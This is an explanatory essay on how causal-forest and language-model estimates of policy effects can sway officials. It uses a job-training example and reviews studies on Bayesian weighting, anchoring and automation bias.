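# How model-generated estimates of policy effects can bias policymakers' judgement

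## Estimates of policy effects and how far a reader should trust them

A government that is considering paying for a job-training course wants to know how many people would find work only because of it. Traditionally, any estimate came from a statistician who analysed a trial or a survey. Machine learning now supplies estimates in two ways. Statistical software fits flexible models to programme records and estimates the effect for different kinds of people. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, predict what a trial of a planned programme would find, based on a description of the programme. Both methods give an official a number, such as "8 percentage points", and the official has to decide how much to trust it.

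An official may fund a course that does little because they treat the 8 as a fact, or turn down a course that works because they dismiss any number a computer produced. To tell these mistakes from sensible reliance, we need a standard for how much the number should influence a person's judgement. That depends on what the number means and how much error it carries.

### What the number means

Take a twelve-week course for unemployed people, and let the outcome be whether a person is in paid work a year after it starts. Each person *i* has two possible outcomes, Y(1) with the course and Y(0) without it. The treatment effect is the difference between them:

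τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)

Since a person either has a job or does not, τ is 1 for someone who is in work because of the course, 0 for someone whose employment it does not change, and −1 for someone it keeps out of work, perhaps because she turned down an offer in order to finish. The average treatment effect is the mean of τ over everyone eligible. If 54 in 100 would be in work without the course and 62 in 100 with it, the average effect is 8 percentage points. The same effect can be described as a rise of about 15 per cent, which sounds much more impressive.

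The conditional average treatment effect is the average effect among people who share given characteristics *x*, or τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]. Suppose half of those eligible have been out of work for more than a year. The course could raise employment by 12 points among them and by 4 points among the rest, and the average would still be 8 points. A ministry that can afford places for only half the applicants will care more about the effect in each group than about the average.

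Even the 12 is an average across people whose individual effects may differ. It could mean that the course gets 12 in every 100 long-term unemployed people into work and makes no difference to the other 88, or that it gets 20 into work and keeps 8 out. *Evaluating AI and Machine Learning Algorithms for Causal Inference*, a set of seminar slides (Imai, 2026), splits the expected squared error of a prediction about one person into how much effects vary among people with the same recorded characteristics and how far the model's estimate is from their average effect. Records on more people reduce only the second part, while reducing the first requires recording other characteristics that explain the variation.

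In practice nobody knows a policy's true effect. Suppose a ministry hands out places on a programme by lottery, and a year later 62 per cent of the winners and 54 per cent of the losers are in work. The difference, 8 points, is the point estimate, the single best guess of the programme's effect. Another draw would have put different people in each group and given a somewhat different figure. The standard error measures the typical size of that chance variation. With about 300 people in each group, it is 4 points. To reduce it to 1 point, the ministry would need sixteen times as many people, about 4,800 in each group.

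A 95 per cent confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from 0.2 to 15.8 points in the small trial and from 6 to 10 in the large one. If analysts repeated the whole trial many times, this method would produce intervals that contain the true effect about 95 per cent of the time. The interval allows only for chance. If the figures come from ordinary records instead of a lottery, and the keenest jobseekers were the ones who signed up, the estimate will be too high, but the interval will not widen to reflect that error.

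### How a causal forest estimates effects for groups

Causal machine learning is the family of methods that use machine learning to estimate effects, where ordinary machine learning predicts outcomes. One popular method for finding out who gains most is the causal forest. Rehill and Biddle (2023), in *Fairness Implications of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation with Machine Learning Methods*, and IZA World of Labor's *Machine learning for causal inference in economics* both describe how it works. Applied to records of jobseekers, some of whom took the course, it goes like this:

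1. From age, schooling, past earnings and so on, the program predicts how likely each person was to take the course and how likely to be in work a year later. It subtracts both predictions from what actually happened, so that the later comparisons rest on what those characteristics do not explain.
2. It draws a random part of the records and searches for the yes-or-no question that divides people into two groups with the most different course effects. The question might be "out of work for more than twelve months?"
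3. It divides each group again in the same way until the groups become small. The result is a causal tree. Within each final group, or leaf, the program estimates the effect by comparing people who took the course with people who did not.
4. It grows thousands of trees, each from a different random part of the records.
5. For a person with given characteristics, it averages over the leaves in which such a person lands.

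An ordinary decision tree splits people by the questions that best predict who will be in work, while the causal tree splits them by questions that separate those whom the course helps a lot from those whom it helps little. IZA World of Labor cites an application to cash transfers in Kenya, in which aid directed at those who would benefit most did significantly better than aid directed by poverty alone.

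Sample size is a limitation, because every split leaves fewer people to compare. Imai gives an example similar to the job-training course, but with earnings rather than employment as the outcome. It uses data from the National Supported Work Demonstration, an American programme that guaranteed disadvantaged workers a job for 9 to 18 months. The data cover 297 participants and a comparison group of 425, with seven background characteristics. Imai ran a causal forest, sorted people into five equal groups from lowest to highest predicted effect, and then measured the effect on annual earnings in each group.

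He did this in two ways. In the first, the forest learned from two thirds of the data and he measured the effects in the remaining third, with about fifty people per group. The estimated effect was $3,400 for the group predicted to gain least and -$850 for the middle group. In the second, he split the data into three parts and held out each in turn. The estimates were then -$3,720 for the group predicted to gain least and $5,320 for the middle group, although only the division of the data had changed and the programme, people and algorithm were the same. The estimate for the group predicted to gain most was positive in both versions, at $7,210 and $4,550, but the interval around the first figure runs from $1,220 to $13,190. An official who saw only one version, without the intervals, could easily have drawn up eligibility rules that the other version contradicts.

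A large dataset would make these figures more stable but wouldn't make them correct. The program can adjust only for characteristics in the records, and it may also adjust for some that it shouldn't. IZA World of Labor gives the example of an analyst estimating the effect of job training on employment. Adjusting for people's current earnings would distort the estimate, because earnings depend both on the training and on having a job. Untrained people with high earnings mostly have jobs already, so trainees compared with them look worse than they should. Methods of this kind are especially prone to this mistake because they give a lot of influence to variables that predict the outcome very well, as current earnings do.

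### How a language model predicts a result

A causal forest needs people who have already taken the course. A language model needs only a description of it. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, collected the plans that economists register in public before they run a study, and gave each model the plan and a precisely worded question, with web search and other tools turned off. One of her questions concerned the effect of a set of pricing offers on the probability that a visitor to a shop buys something, in percentage points. For the training course the question would run: what will be the effect of the offer of a place, relative to no offer, on the probability of being in paid work twelve months later, in percentage points? The prompt asks for a mean and for several quantiles, such as the value that the result has a 10 per cent chance of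 falling below. (Her newest model's median miss was 0.053 standard deviations, which for an employment rate near one half comes to about 2.6 points.)

Vivalt asked the models to predict the figure that the study would report, so the range between such quantiles includes the chance error of a study that nobody has yet run. It is therefore not a confidence interval for the effect of the course. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 5 points and the planned trial has a standard error of 4, the uncertainty about the true effect alone is the square root of 25 − 16, or 3 points, because variances add. A reader who takes the whole range as uncertainty about the effect will think the forecast vaguer than it is.

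Researchers can also use a model to predict an effect indirectly. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) prompted the model to answer as a representative sample of Americans would, once after the treatment group's material and once after the comparison group's. They took the difference between the two sets of simulated answers as the predicted effect. This suits the survey experiments they studied, where the outcome is itself an answer to a question. It is less clear whether a simulated jobseeker can accurately report whether they will be in work in a year's time.

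Researchers can also train a model further on past results. *Leveraging LLMs for Predictive Insights in Food Policy and Behavioral Interventions* (Kaiser, Lohmann and colleagues, 2024) describes training GPT-3.5 Turbo, now several generations old, on over 200 effect sizes from 74 articles on measures such as those against food waste. It presents the resulting model, PREDICT, as a decision-support tool for policymakers. The prompts were templates with slots for the intervention, target group, place and sample size, and their wording greatly affected the output. The version trained on the longest template never produced an effect size, while two versions with shorter templates always did.

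The two kinds of estimate therefore rest on different evidence, though an official may see the same "8 points" from either. A causal forest uses data on people who took this course, while a language model relies on whatever patterns it learned from text about other courses in other places.

### Why a risk score is a different number

Many public agencies already use a third kind of number, the risk score. It estimates the chance of an outcome, such as a jobseeker still being out of work in a year, but not how any intervention would change that chance.

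Suppose that among jobseekers over 55, 80 per cent would still be out of work in a year without the course and 78 per cent with it. Among those under 25, the figures are 45 and 30 per cent. If an agency gives places to the people most likely to stay unemployed, it will fill the course with older people, whose unemployment rate falls by only 2 percentage points. Younger people would get the places if the agency chose those the course helps most, since their rate falls by 15 points. The agency may still reasonably prefer the older group because their need is greater, but it should not expect the course to get many of them into work.

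Some employment services have treated a jobseeker's risk of unemployment as a measure of how much a programme would help them. *Bridging the gap* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Austrian public employment service used a model to sort jobseekers into three groups by their risk of long-term unemployment. It gave the middle group priority for support and the high-risk and low-risk groups limited access to its programmes. If the aim is to get the most out of the programmes, this approach assumes that people at medium risk gain most from them, but a risk score contains no information about who gains most. The paper adds that programmes often work differently even for people with the same score.

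Some decisions require only a prediction of risk. One example is hip and knee replacement. A patient who will probably die within the year is unlikely to live long enough for the benefits to outweigh the costs of the operation, so a prediction of death is enough to advise against it. That prediction is not enough to decide which of the other patients should have surgery first.

Past decisions can also bias risk scores. If an employment service used to give its best courses to the people at highest risk, its records show those people doing better than they would have without help. A model trained on those records will understate their risk, and the error will become apparent only when the service starts giving the courses to other people.

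The distinction also matters for the evidence on bias. Rehill and Biddle note that the documented cases of governments misusing such systems all involve models that predict outcomes, so any lessons about effect estimates are drawn by analogy.

### Why users seldom find out that an estimate was wrong

The analogy is weak on feedback. An agency can check a risk score by waiting to see what happens. If the score gives a hundred people an 80 per cent chance of being out of work in a year, about eighty of them should be. If only fifty are, either something is wrong with the model or the agency's help has changed the outcome.

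Nobody can check an effect estimate like that directly, because nobody observes the same person both with and without the course. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Suppose the ministry funds the course because of the estimated 8-point effect, and a year later 62 per cent of the trainees are in work. Without the course, 54 per cent would have been in work if the estimate was right, and 60 per cent if the true effect was 2 points, but the ministry sees 62 per cent either way. A general recovery in hiring would raise the figure further and make both the course and the model look successful.

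A comparison group, ideally one drawn by lottery, can expose the error. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues point out that cost and ethics rule out a lottery in many public settings. Analysts must then rely on records and on assumptions that the records cannot confirm. They assume that no unrecorded trait influences both who takes the course and who finds work, that people of every recorded type had some chance of taking the course and some chance of missing it, and that one person's course does not affect another person's prospects. The last assumption is doubtful for job training, since a trainee who gets a vacancy may be taking it from somebody else.

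Governments often do not evaluate their programmes even when they could. Rehill and Biddle cite a report by Britain's National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, which found that only 8 per cent of the government's major spending initiatives had robust evaluation plans. Officials who use effect estimates therefore mostly cannot learn as a weather forecaster does, by checking each forecast against the next day's weather. A model can still build up a track record across many programmes, as Vivalt does by comparing forecasts with later trial results, but someone has to compile that record deliberately because running one programme does not produce it.

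### How far an estimate should move a reader

Without feedback, a reader needs some other way to judge how much belief a number deserves. Bayes' rule provides one. Before seeing the estimate the official has a prior, a best guess together with a degree of uncertainty. Let the guess be that the course raises employment by 2 points, with a standard deviation of 2, so that she thinks it about two-thirds likely that the true effect lies between 0 and 4. Now treat the estimate as the true effect plus an error that averages zero. (Vivalt writes down the same model for the results of trials.) If the prior and the error both follow bell curves and are independent of each other, her belief after seeing the estimate, the posterior, should be:

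posterior mean = prior mean + k × (estimate − prior mean)

k = prior variance / (prior variance + estimate variance)

Here k, the weight on the estimate, is the fraction of the distance from her prior to the estimate that her belief should move. An estimate of 8 is 6 points above her guess. That gap could come from the course being better than she thought or from error in the estimate. The weight k is the share of such gaps, in squared terms, that one should expect to come from the course.

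Her prior variance is 2² = 4. If the standard error is 4, the estimate variance is 16, k is 4/20 = 0.2, and she should move from 2 to 3.2. If the standard error is 1, k is 4/5 = 0.8 and she should move to 6.8. The headline number is 8 both times. Compare a reader who goes halfway towards any estimate he sees, so that his k is always 0.5, in a case where the course pays for itself only if it raises employment by more than 4 points:

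| Standard error | Correct k | Correct belief | Correct decision | Belief at k = 0.5 | His decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 0.2 | 3.2 points | Do not fund | 5 points | Fund |
| 1 point | 0.8 | 6.8 points | Fund | 5 points | Fund |

He believes 5 both times. On the noisy estimate, he wrongly pays for the course because he expects 50 extra people in work per thousand trainees, when he should expect 32 and needs 40 to break even. On the precise estimate, his figure is 1.8 points too low, but he still makes the right decision because 5 and 6.8 are both above the break-even point of 4. If the break-even point were 6, he would wrongly turn the course down. The same habit can therefore be over-reliance, meaning more weight than the number's accuracy warrants, in one case and under-reliance in another. To show that people who move halfway towards a model's estimate are biased, researchers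 also need to know what k should have been.

The formula is harder to apply to estimates from models, mainly because "estimate variance" has to include every source of error, and the reported standard error does not. Suppose a causal forest reports 8 points with a standard error of 1, but unrecorded differences between trainees and others could easily shift the estimate by another 3. The variance is then 1 + 9 = 10, the right k drops from 0.8 to 0.29, and the right belief is 3.7. That is below the bar, so the decision changes even though the reported estimate and standard error are the same. A language model's estimate may have no standard error in the usual sense, in which case the size of the model's past errors on similar programmes has to be used instead.

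The other two conditions can fail too. Estimates that run high on average, as the simulated effects of Ashokkumar and colleagues did, need scaling down before the formula applies. And the official's prior may come from the same published evaluations the language model was trained on. If so, a forecast that agrees with her partly repeats evidence she has already counted, and it should raise her confidence less than the formula implies.

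### The concern in four premises

The worry about policymakers and model-made estimates is easier to test once its parts are separate:

1. Officials see estimates of this sort when they make decisions.
2. The estimates move their beliefs further than the evidence warrants.
3. The extra movement changes what they decide.
4. The changed decisions are worse than the ones they would have made otherwise.

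The supply of such estimates is growing. Social Finance's *Training Provider CoP Concept Note 1* (2026) invites American training providers to have the effects of their courses estimated from federal earnings records. According to the note, the matching method it uses has held up against randomised trials. Brown University's *Workforce Development Policy Lab* plans to use large datasets to find out which training programmes, many of them government-funded, lead to better-paid careers. This growth does not show that officials read the estimates. In 2023 Rehill and Biddle wrote that policymakers were not yet widely using causal forests. They argued that the complexity of these models could lead people to defer to them, but said there was no evidence either way on whether the tools did a specific harm in practice.

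Testing the second premise requires measuring how officials update their beliefs, because it concerns the gap between the weight a reader actually gives an estimate and the correct weight, k. The third premise can fail even when the second holds. If the course had been worth funding at any effect above 2 points, the reader who believed the effect was 5 points and the reader who believed it was 3.2 would both have funded it. Decisions also don't usually follow directly from evaluations. Rehill and Biddle describe several stages in between, including consultation, at which other people can discount a number that one official took too seriously.

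The fourth premise depends on what the official would have done without the model. Vivalt argues that where no trial exists, a forecast is useful if it is better than the guess the official would otherwise rely on. For example, when the estimate is noisy, the halfway reader funds a course that is expected to fall 0.8 points short of paying for itself. A colleague who ignores every estimate and stays at 2 avoids that mistake, but when the estimate is precise, she turns down a course that is expected to do 2.8 points better than break even. If noisy and precise estimates are equally common, the halfway reader does less damage than his colleague.

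## Anchoring on the model's number

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Each person first watched the spin of a wheel marked from 0 to 100, which was rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the number it stopped on. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people who saw 10 and 45 per cent among people who saw 65.

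The numbers on the wheel were 55 points apart and people's estimates were 20 points apart, so the estimates shifted by about 36 per cent of the difference between the wheel's numbers. They should not have shifted at all, because a number from a wheel carries no information about the answer. Psychologists use the term anchoring for the influence that a number seen first has on a later judgement, beyond what the information it carries would justify.

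An official who reads "8 percentage points" at the top of a briefing, before she has thought about the training course herself, may be anchored in the same way. But her number, unlike the one from the wheel, is evidence about the question she is judging. She should therefore move towards it by the weight k, the share of the distance that its accuracy warrants. Anchoring can account for only part of any movement beyond that. Most experiments on people and algorithms measure the whole movement, so their results are harder to interpret than those of the wheel experiment.

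### Why an arbitrary number pulls

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. Someone who starts at 65 works down to the first figure that seems plausible, while someone who starts at 10 works up and stops at a lower one. Adjusting from an anchor can be a sensible way to save effort. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, gives the example of a buyer who prices a four-bedroom house by starting from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door.

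Many psychologists now prefer an explanation based on selective recall. To decide whether the answer is above or below 65, people look for reasons why it might be 65, and those reasons are still on their minds when they make their own estimate. This would explain why an anchor for the height of the Brandenburg Gate shifts guesses about its height much more than guesses about its width.

People may also take the number as a hint. Someone asked whether Elvis Presley was older or younger than 75 when he died might reasonably assume that the questioner had a reason for choosing 75. They would have no reason to assume this about a number from a wheel they believed was spun at random. Readers may also take 8.3 as a careful measurement and 8 as a rough guess, though software will print the decimal whether or not the estimate is that precise.

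These explanations suggest different advice for the official. If she stops adjusting away from the 8 too soon, more time should help. If the 8 has made her think of reasons why the course might work, she needs to look for reasons why it might not. If she takes the 8 as a hint, it should stop influencing her once she learns that it is arbitrary.

In one of the experiments in *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025), Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott asked two groups of the Israeli public in July 2024 about the likelihood of a recession that quarter. They asked one group whether it was higher or lower than 10 per cent and the other whether it was higher or lower than 80 per cent, then asked both for an estimate. The groups' average estimates differed by 16 points, or 23 per cent of the 70-point gap between the anchors. When the researchers asked again about nine days later, without an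 anchor, the averages still differed by 4.7 points.

They argue that selective recall explains this best, because an effect that lasts for days cannot be a momentary change in how people use the answer scale. That does seem to rule out the scale explanation, but the effect would also last if respondents had taken the 80 as a hint about the right answer. They saw an ordinary survey question, and nothing in its wording told them that the 80 was arbitrary.

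How much an anchor shifts people's estimates also depends on where it falls. In an earlier round the researchers used anchors of 5 and 40 per cent, both below what most people already believed, and the groups' estimates ended up only 3.5 points apart. In a later round they tried 51 anchors between 0 and 100 per cent, and each anchor from 0 to 40 produced an average estimate of around 43 per cent. By analogy, a model that put the effect of the course at 60 points might do less harm than one that put it at a believable but wrong 8.

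An anchored belief can affect other choices. The researchers asked people whether the average household gives more or less than either 120 or 12,000 shekels a year to charity. The higher anchor raised both their estimates of the average and the amount they said they would donate out of a 100,000-shekel prize. In the first round, a tenfold increase in the estimate nearly doubled the intended donation.

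### Following a model said to be 85 per cent accurate

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an AI model's advice works as an anchor. The researchers gave 47 online workers ten facts about each student in a series, such as the parents' education and the number of past failures, along with a statistical model's prediction of whether the student would pass or fail a class. The workers first practised on 15 students. The researchers told them that the model was 85 per cent accurate, which was true for those 15.

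In the main task, the researchers reversed the model's verdict on 8 of the 36 students. They chose students whom the model had judged correctly and whom a practised worker had some chance of judging correctly. As a result, only 58 per cent of the verdicts that workers saw were right. If people adjust away from an anchor until they run out of time, those with more time should reject more of the reversed verdicts. Workers rejected 48 per cent of them when given 10 seconds per student and 67 per cent when given 25 seconds. The trend was only just distinguishable from zero, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per extra second.

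A second experiment, with 479 workers, included a group who never saw the model's verdicts. When the model was wrong and its confidence was low, this group was right 61.8 per cent of the time. Workers who had the same 25 seconds but saw the verdict were right 37.5 per cent of the time. Rastogi and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to anchoring bias.

Collins disagrees, arguing that the workers had good reason to follow the model because they had heard it was 85 per cent accurate and had seen it perform that well in practice. Anyone who uses a source will do worse when it is wrong than they would have done without it. The workers could have avoided that loss only by ignoring the model altogether, and they would then have lost its benefit on the students it judged correctly, where the groups with advice did much better than the group without.

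Rastogi and colleagues' formula for anchoring helps make this objection precise. A person multiplies the odds from their own reading of the facts by the odds from the model's verdict, and anchoring means raising the verdict's odds to a power β greater than 1. Suppose a worker thinks, from the facts alone, that a student is 60 per cent likely to pass, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, but the model predicts that the student will fail. Assume also that the model is equally accurate for passes and fails, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the worker's.

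| Accuracy the worker believes | β | Odds for "fail" from the verdict | Final odds for "fail" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 per cent | 1 | 5.7 | 3.8 | Fail |
| 58 per cent | 1 | 1.4 | 0.9 | Pass |
| 58 per cent | 2 | 2.0 | 1.3 | Fail |

Rastogi and colleagues measured how often workers agreed with the model. This measure cannot distinguish an unbiased worker who believes the 85 per cent figure from an anchored worker who knows that the model is right only 58 per cent of the time, because both answer "fail".

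The effect of time has the same problem, because sensible updating also predicts that people will reject more bad advice when they have longer to think. A worker with 25 seconds can read more of the facts and form a firmer opinion, and someone with a firmer opinion should give the model less weight.

Collins adds that the changes that made workers less likely to follow wrong advice also made them less likely to follow right advice. Overall accuracy therefore hardly varied. It was 61.9 per cent for workers without the model, 60 per cent for the model alone and between 61.0 and 61.9 per cent in the four groups that saw its advice.

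One of those four groups got more time for the low-confidence verdicts and also saw a label showing whether the model's confidence was low or high. When a low-confidence verdict was wrong, this group was right 43.8 per cent of the time, against 37.5 per cent for a group with the same timing but no labels. Its overall accuracy was not significantly better. Still, the labels gave workers a reason to give some verdicts more weight than others, which more time alone does not do. An official reading effect estimates needs a similar guide to how far to trust each one.

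### How to separate anchoring from sensible updating

One way to isolate anchoring is to give people a number they know is uninformative. If the official's guess for the course is 2 points, and it rises to 3 after she draws an 8 from a hat, the whole increase is anchoring. Such experiments have found anchoring among professionals too. In 2006 Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had legal professionals roll a pair of loaded dice before proposing a prison sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number proposed eight months on average, compared with five months for those who rolled a low number.

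Researchers can instead compare k, the weight a real estimate should get, with the weight people give it. When the model's 8 has a standard error of 4, k is 0.2 and the official should move only to 3.2. If she moves to 4.4, she has given the estimate a weight of 0.4, twice what it should be, and she will fund a course that needs an effect of 4 points to pay for itself. This comparison is harder, because researchers have to know how large the model's errors are and how uncertain the official was beforehand. Asking for her guess before she sees the estimate may also change how she uses it.

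The comparison with k will detect over-reliance whatever its cause. The official may have moved to 4.4 because of anchoring, or because she thinks the model is more accurate than it is. The difference matters because showing her the model's record of past errors would correct a mistaken belief about its accuracy but might do little about anchoring. Ideally, a study of effect estimates would use both methods, showing some officials the model's 8 and others an 8 that they know was drawn from a hat. Each of the studies below does part of this.

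### Shifted risk scores

Researchers have tested whether people anchor on scores from COMPAS, a program that many American courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. They gave online workers the profiles of 40 real defendants. They showed one group each defendant's COMPAS score minus 3 points and the other group the score plus 3, keeping both within a scale from 0 to 10. The workers then gave their own risk scores, which averaged 3.88 in the first group and 5.96 in the second. The researchers calculated that, averaged over the defendants, the gap between the two groups' scores was 57 per cent of the gap between the scores they had been shown.

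The groups read the same profiles, so the difference must come from the scores. But the anchoring index of 57 per cent does not show how much of the movement was a mistake. The workers thought they were seeing genuine COMPAS scores, and it was reasonable to give those some weight. On these 40 defendants, COMPAS's predictions were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 54.2 per cent for workers who did not see its scores.

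A companion experiment gave 225 workers either no score, the genuine score, or the genuine score with a warning that such scores might be unfair to minorities. Workers who saw the score made correct yes-or-no predictions 51.0 per cent of the time, no better than workers who saw none, and the warning made no significant difference. This makes the earlier result more puzzling, because people who move halfway towards a better predictor should improve. Perhaps the scores changed the risk ratings that workers wrote down more than they changed their yes-or-no predictions. If officials behave in the same way, a model's estimate could change the effect they expect from a course without changing whether they fund it.

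### Pathologists and a countdown

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured how much weight experts give to a model's number. Twenty-eight experts, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with a model's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

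In their final answers, the experts gave a weight of 0.44 to the model's estimates and 0.55 to their own earlier ones. Rosbach and colleagues call this a moderate anchoring effect. They compare it with earlier research on advice, in which people typically moved about 30 per cent of the way towards the adviser's answer. They also compare it with a benchmark of 50 per cent for rational use of independent advice. But by the formula for k, 50 per cent is right only if the adviser's errors are about as large as one's own. Some experts consistently did better than the model and others did worse, so a weight of 0.44 could be too high for some and too low for others.

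The measured weight may also be inflated, because no group judged the images twice without the model. An expert who looks at an image again may well give a more accurate estimate the second time. Since the model's estimates also track the truth to some extent, her final answers would then be closer to the model's than her first estimates were, even if she never looked at its number. The analysis would count some of that shift as weight on the model.

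The weight experts gave the model rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the countdown, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as stronger anchoring under time pressure. However, the countdown also raised the average error of the experts' unaided estimates from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points, and people should lean more on the model when their own estimates become less reliable. If 0.41 was the right weight without the countdown, the larger errors alone would raise the right weight to about 0.47, so almost all of the increase could be sensible updating. This calculation assumes that the variance of the experts' errors is proportional to the square of their average error, and that the model's errors are independent of theirs.

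With the model's help, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The effect on decisions was less clear. A sample needs at least 25 per cent tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing, so an estimate on the wrong side of that threshold can lead to a misleading test. In 38 of the 560 judgements made with the model, an expert followed it from the correct side to the wrong one, and in 29 an expert followed it from the wrong side to the correct one. By this count, the model caused slightly more wrong calls than it corrected.

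The same could happen with the training course if many of a ministry's options have effects close to the break-even point. An estimate that makes the official's beliefs more accurate overall can still move some of them to the wrong side of that point. The harm depends on the size of the errors as well as their number, since wrongly funding a course with a true effect of 3.9 points does very little harm when the break-even point is 4.

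More experienced experts gave the model less weight. Experience may therefore protect people from anchoring, but Rosbach and colleagues point out that it may also lead them to underuse accurate advice.

### Anchors in public management

Most anchoring experiments on public officials have used numbers that did not come from a model. *Prospect Theory Goes Public* (Bellé, Belardinelli and Cantarelli, 2018) reports one such experiment, in which public employees in Italy set the maximum number of days that staff could take to answer emails from citizens. The average limit was 32 days among those who first saw a low number and 53 among those who first saw a high one.

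Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues (2020), in *Designing to Debias*, repeated this experiment with 1,221 public employees in the United Kingdom, about three in ten of them managers. They also repeated an earlier experiment by the same Italian team, in which participants rated an employee's performance from 0 to 100 after seeing a previous rating. The averages were:

| Task | Country | After a low anchor | After a high anchor | Gap |
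|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days to answer an email | Italy | 31.8 | 53.1 | 21.3 |
| Days to answer an email | United Kingdom | 3.7 | 23.7 | 20.0 |
| Performance rating | Italy | 71.1 | 88.5 | 17.4 |
| Performance rating | United Kingdom | 69.7 | 88.2 | 18.6 |

Nagtegaal and colleagues describe the anchors' effect on reply times as medium in Italy and very large in Britain, although the gap in days was about the same. Their measure of effect size divides the gap by the spread of answers, and the British answers were much closer together. Both managers and other employees responded to the anchors.

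Neither task shows how much of the response was a mistake. Last year's rating is evidence about an employee, since people who did well last year often do well again. There is no correct number of days for answering an email, and a participant might take the number in the question for the usual practice. The results do show that officials will move a long way towards a number they are shown, at least in an online survey where their answers have no consequences.

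The British study also tested a way to reduce the pull by having some participants write down two reasons why the anchor was wrong before they answered. This narrowed the gap from 20.0 to 13.8 days in one task and from 18.6 to 9.8 rating points in the other, as expected if selective recall contributes to anchoring. But participants learned from the instructions whether the anchor was too high or too low, which was a strong hint about the answer. Nobody knows whether a real effect estimate is too high or too low. An official who has to explain why 8 points is too high will probably lower her estimate even when the true effect is 10.

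### Scoring proposals before and after an AI assessment

A trial by Banal-Estañol et al. (2025), in *Do AI-Generated Assessments Affect Social Impact Scoring by Human Evaluators?*, comes closer to an official's task. Its participants assess project proposals for a funding agency. They read a proposal, score its expected social impact from 1 to 10, read an assessment written by Google's Gemini model, and decide whether to change their score. The researchers planned for about 802 reviews by 149 assessors: 30 outside experts, 42 staff who score proposals for the programme, and 77 volunteers from elsewhere in the agency.

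The computer randomly assigns one kind of assessment to each proposal. One version lists evidence from the proposal in neutral language to explain the AI's score. Another presents the same evidence in language meant to persuade. For a few proposals, the assessors learn that no AI assessment exists, but they can still change their score. These cases show how much people revise simply because they have a second chance, a comparison missing from the pathology study.

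The neutral and persuasive versions contain the same evidence, so an assessor who responds only to evidence should change their judgement by the same amount after reading either. If the persuasive version changes judgements more, the extra change must come from its wording, not from the evidence or a number. The trial has no arm with an arbitrary score, so it cannot isolate the kind of anchoring seen in the wheel experiment.

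The study may be able to show whether the assessors gave the AI too much weight. The researchers have survey data on the outcomes of some funded proposals, and they plan to check how well the human and AI scores predicted them. They could then use the errors in both sets of scores to estimate how far an assessor should have moved towards the AI's score. However, the data cover only funded proposals, and the AI might be better or worse at judging those the agency rejected.

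The design is weaker for the staff who normally score the proposals, whose behaviour matters most to the agency. They had recently scored most of their proposals at work, so they read the AI's text without scoring those again. Each of them scores only one proposal, from an earlier year, afresh before reading the AI's text. The registry entry, last updated in January 2026, lists the trial as still in development and reports no results.

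## Automation bias and selective adherence among officials

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to fail to act because the system gives no alert, instead of checking the available evidence. For example, an assessor in a hurry might copy an AI's score for a proposal without reading the proposal. This differs from reading the AI's review and then rescoring the proposal, which still involves judgement even if the AI's score strongly influences the result.

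The term "automation bias" comes from aviation. By the mid-1990s, computers could fly an airliner, work out a fuel-efficient route and diagnose faults. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) discussed the bias this might produce, and how to counter it, in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*. They and later researchers distinguish two errors. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the system without checking it, or despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

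### What each error would look like in a ministry

Suppose the ministry's file on the training course contains two estimates of its effect. One is a model's estimate of 8 points, with a standard error of 4. The other is from a lottery trial of the same course in a neighbouring region, which found 1 point, with a standard error of 1. If the true effect is the same in both regions and the official has no strong view of her own, she should weight each estimate by the inverse of its variance. The trial then counts sixteen times as much as the model, and her best estimate is 1.4 points. This is below the 4 points the course needs to pay for itself, so she should turn it down.

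An official who funds the course because of the estimate of 8, without opening the trial report, makes an error of commission. An anchored official reads the report and takes it seriously but, having started from 8, lowers her estimate only to 3. That is about twice what it should be, though she still makes the right decision. Requiring officials to read the trial report would help the first official but do much less for the second, who has already read it.

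Officials can make an error of omission even when the software shows them no estimate. Suppose software reviews the ministry's courses every month and flags any whose estimated effect has fallen below 4 points, but has no data on attendance. The training provider reports in letters that half the trainees now leave in the second week. Because no flag appears, nobody acts on the letters.

### The cockpit experiments

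*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew eight flights on a simulator. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

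Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. This is clearer evidence of a mistake than the student-grading experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, where workers could check the model only against their own uncertain reading of the facts. Here the gauges were always correct and anyone could find the right answer by looking at them, so students had no reason to give any weight to an instruction that contradicted them.

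The students had underestimated the aid. They guessed that it announced about 81 per cent of events and that about 82 per cent of its instructions were correct, when both figures were 94 per cent. People can therefore rely too much on a system even when they believe it is worse than it is, so publishing a model's record of past errors may not be enough to make the ministry's officials check its estimates.

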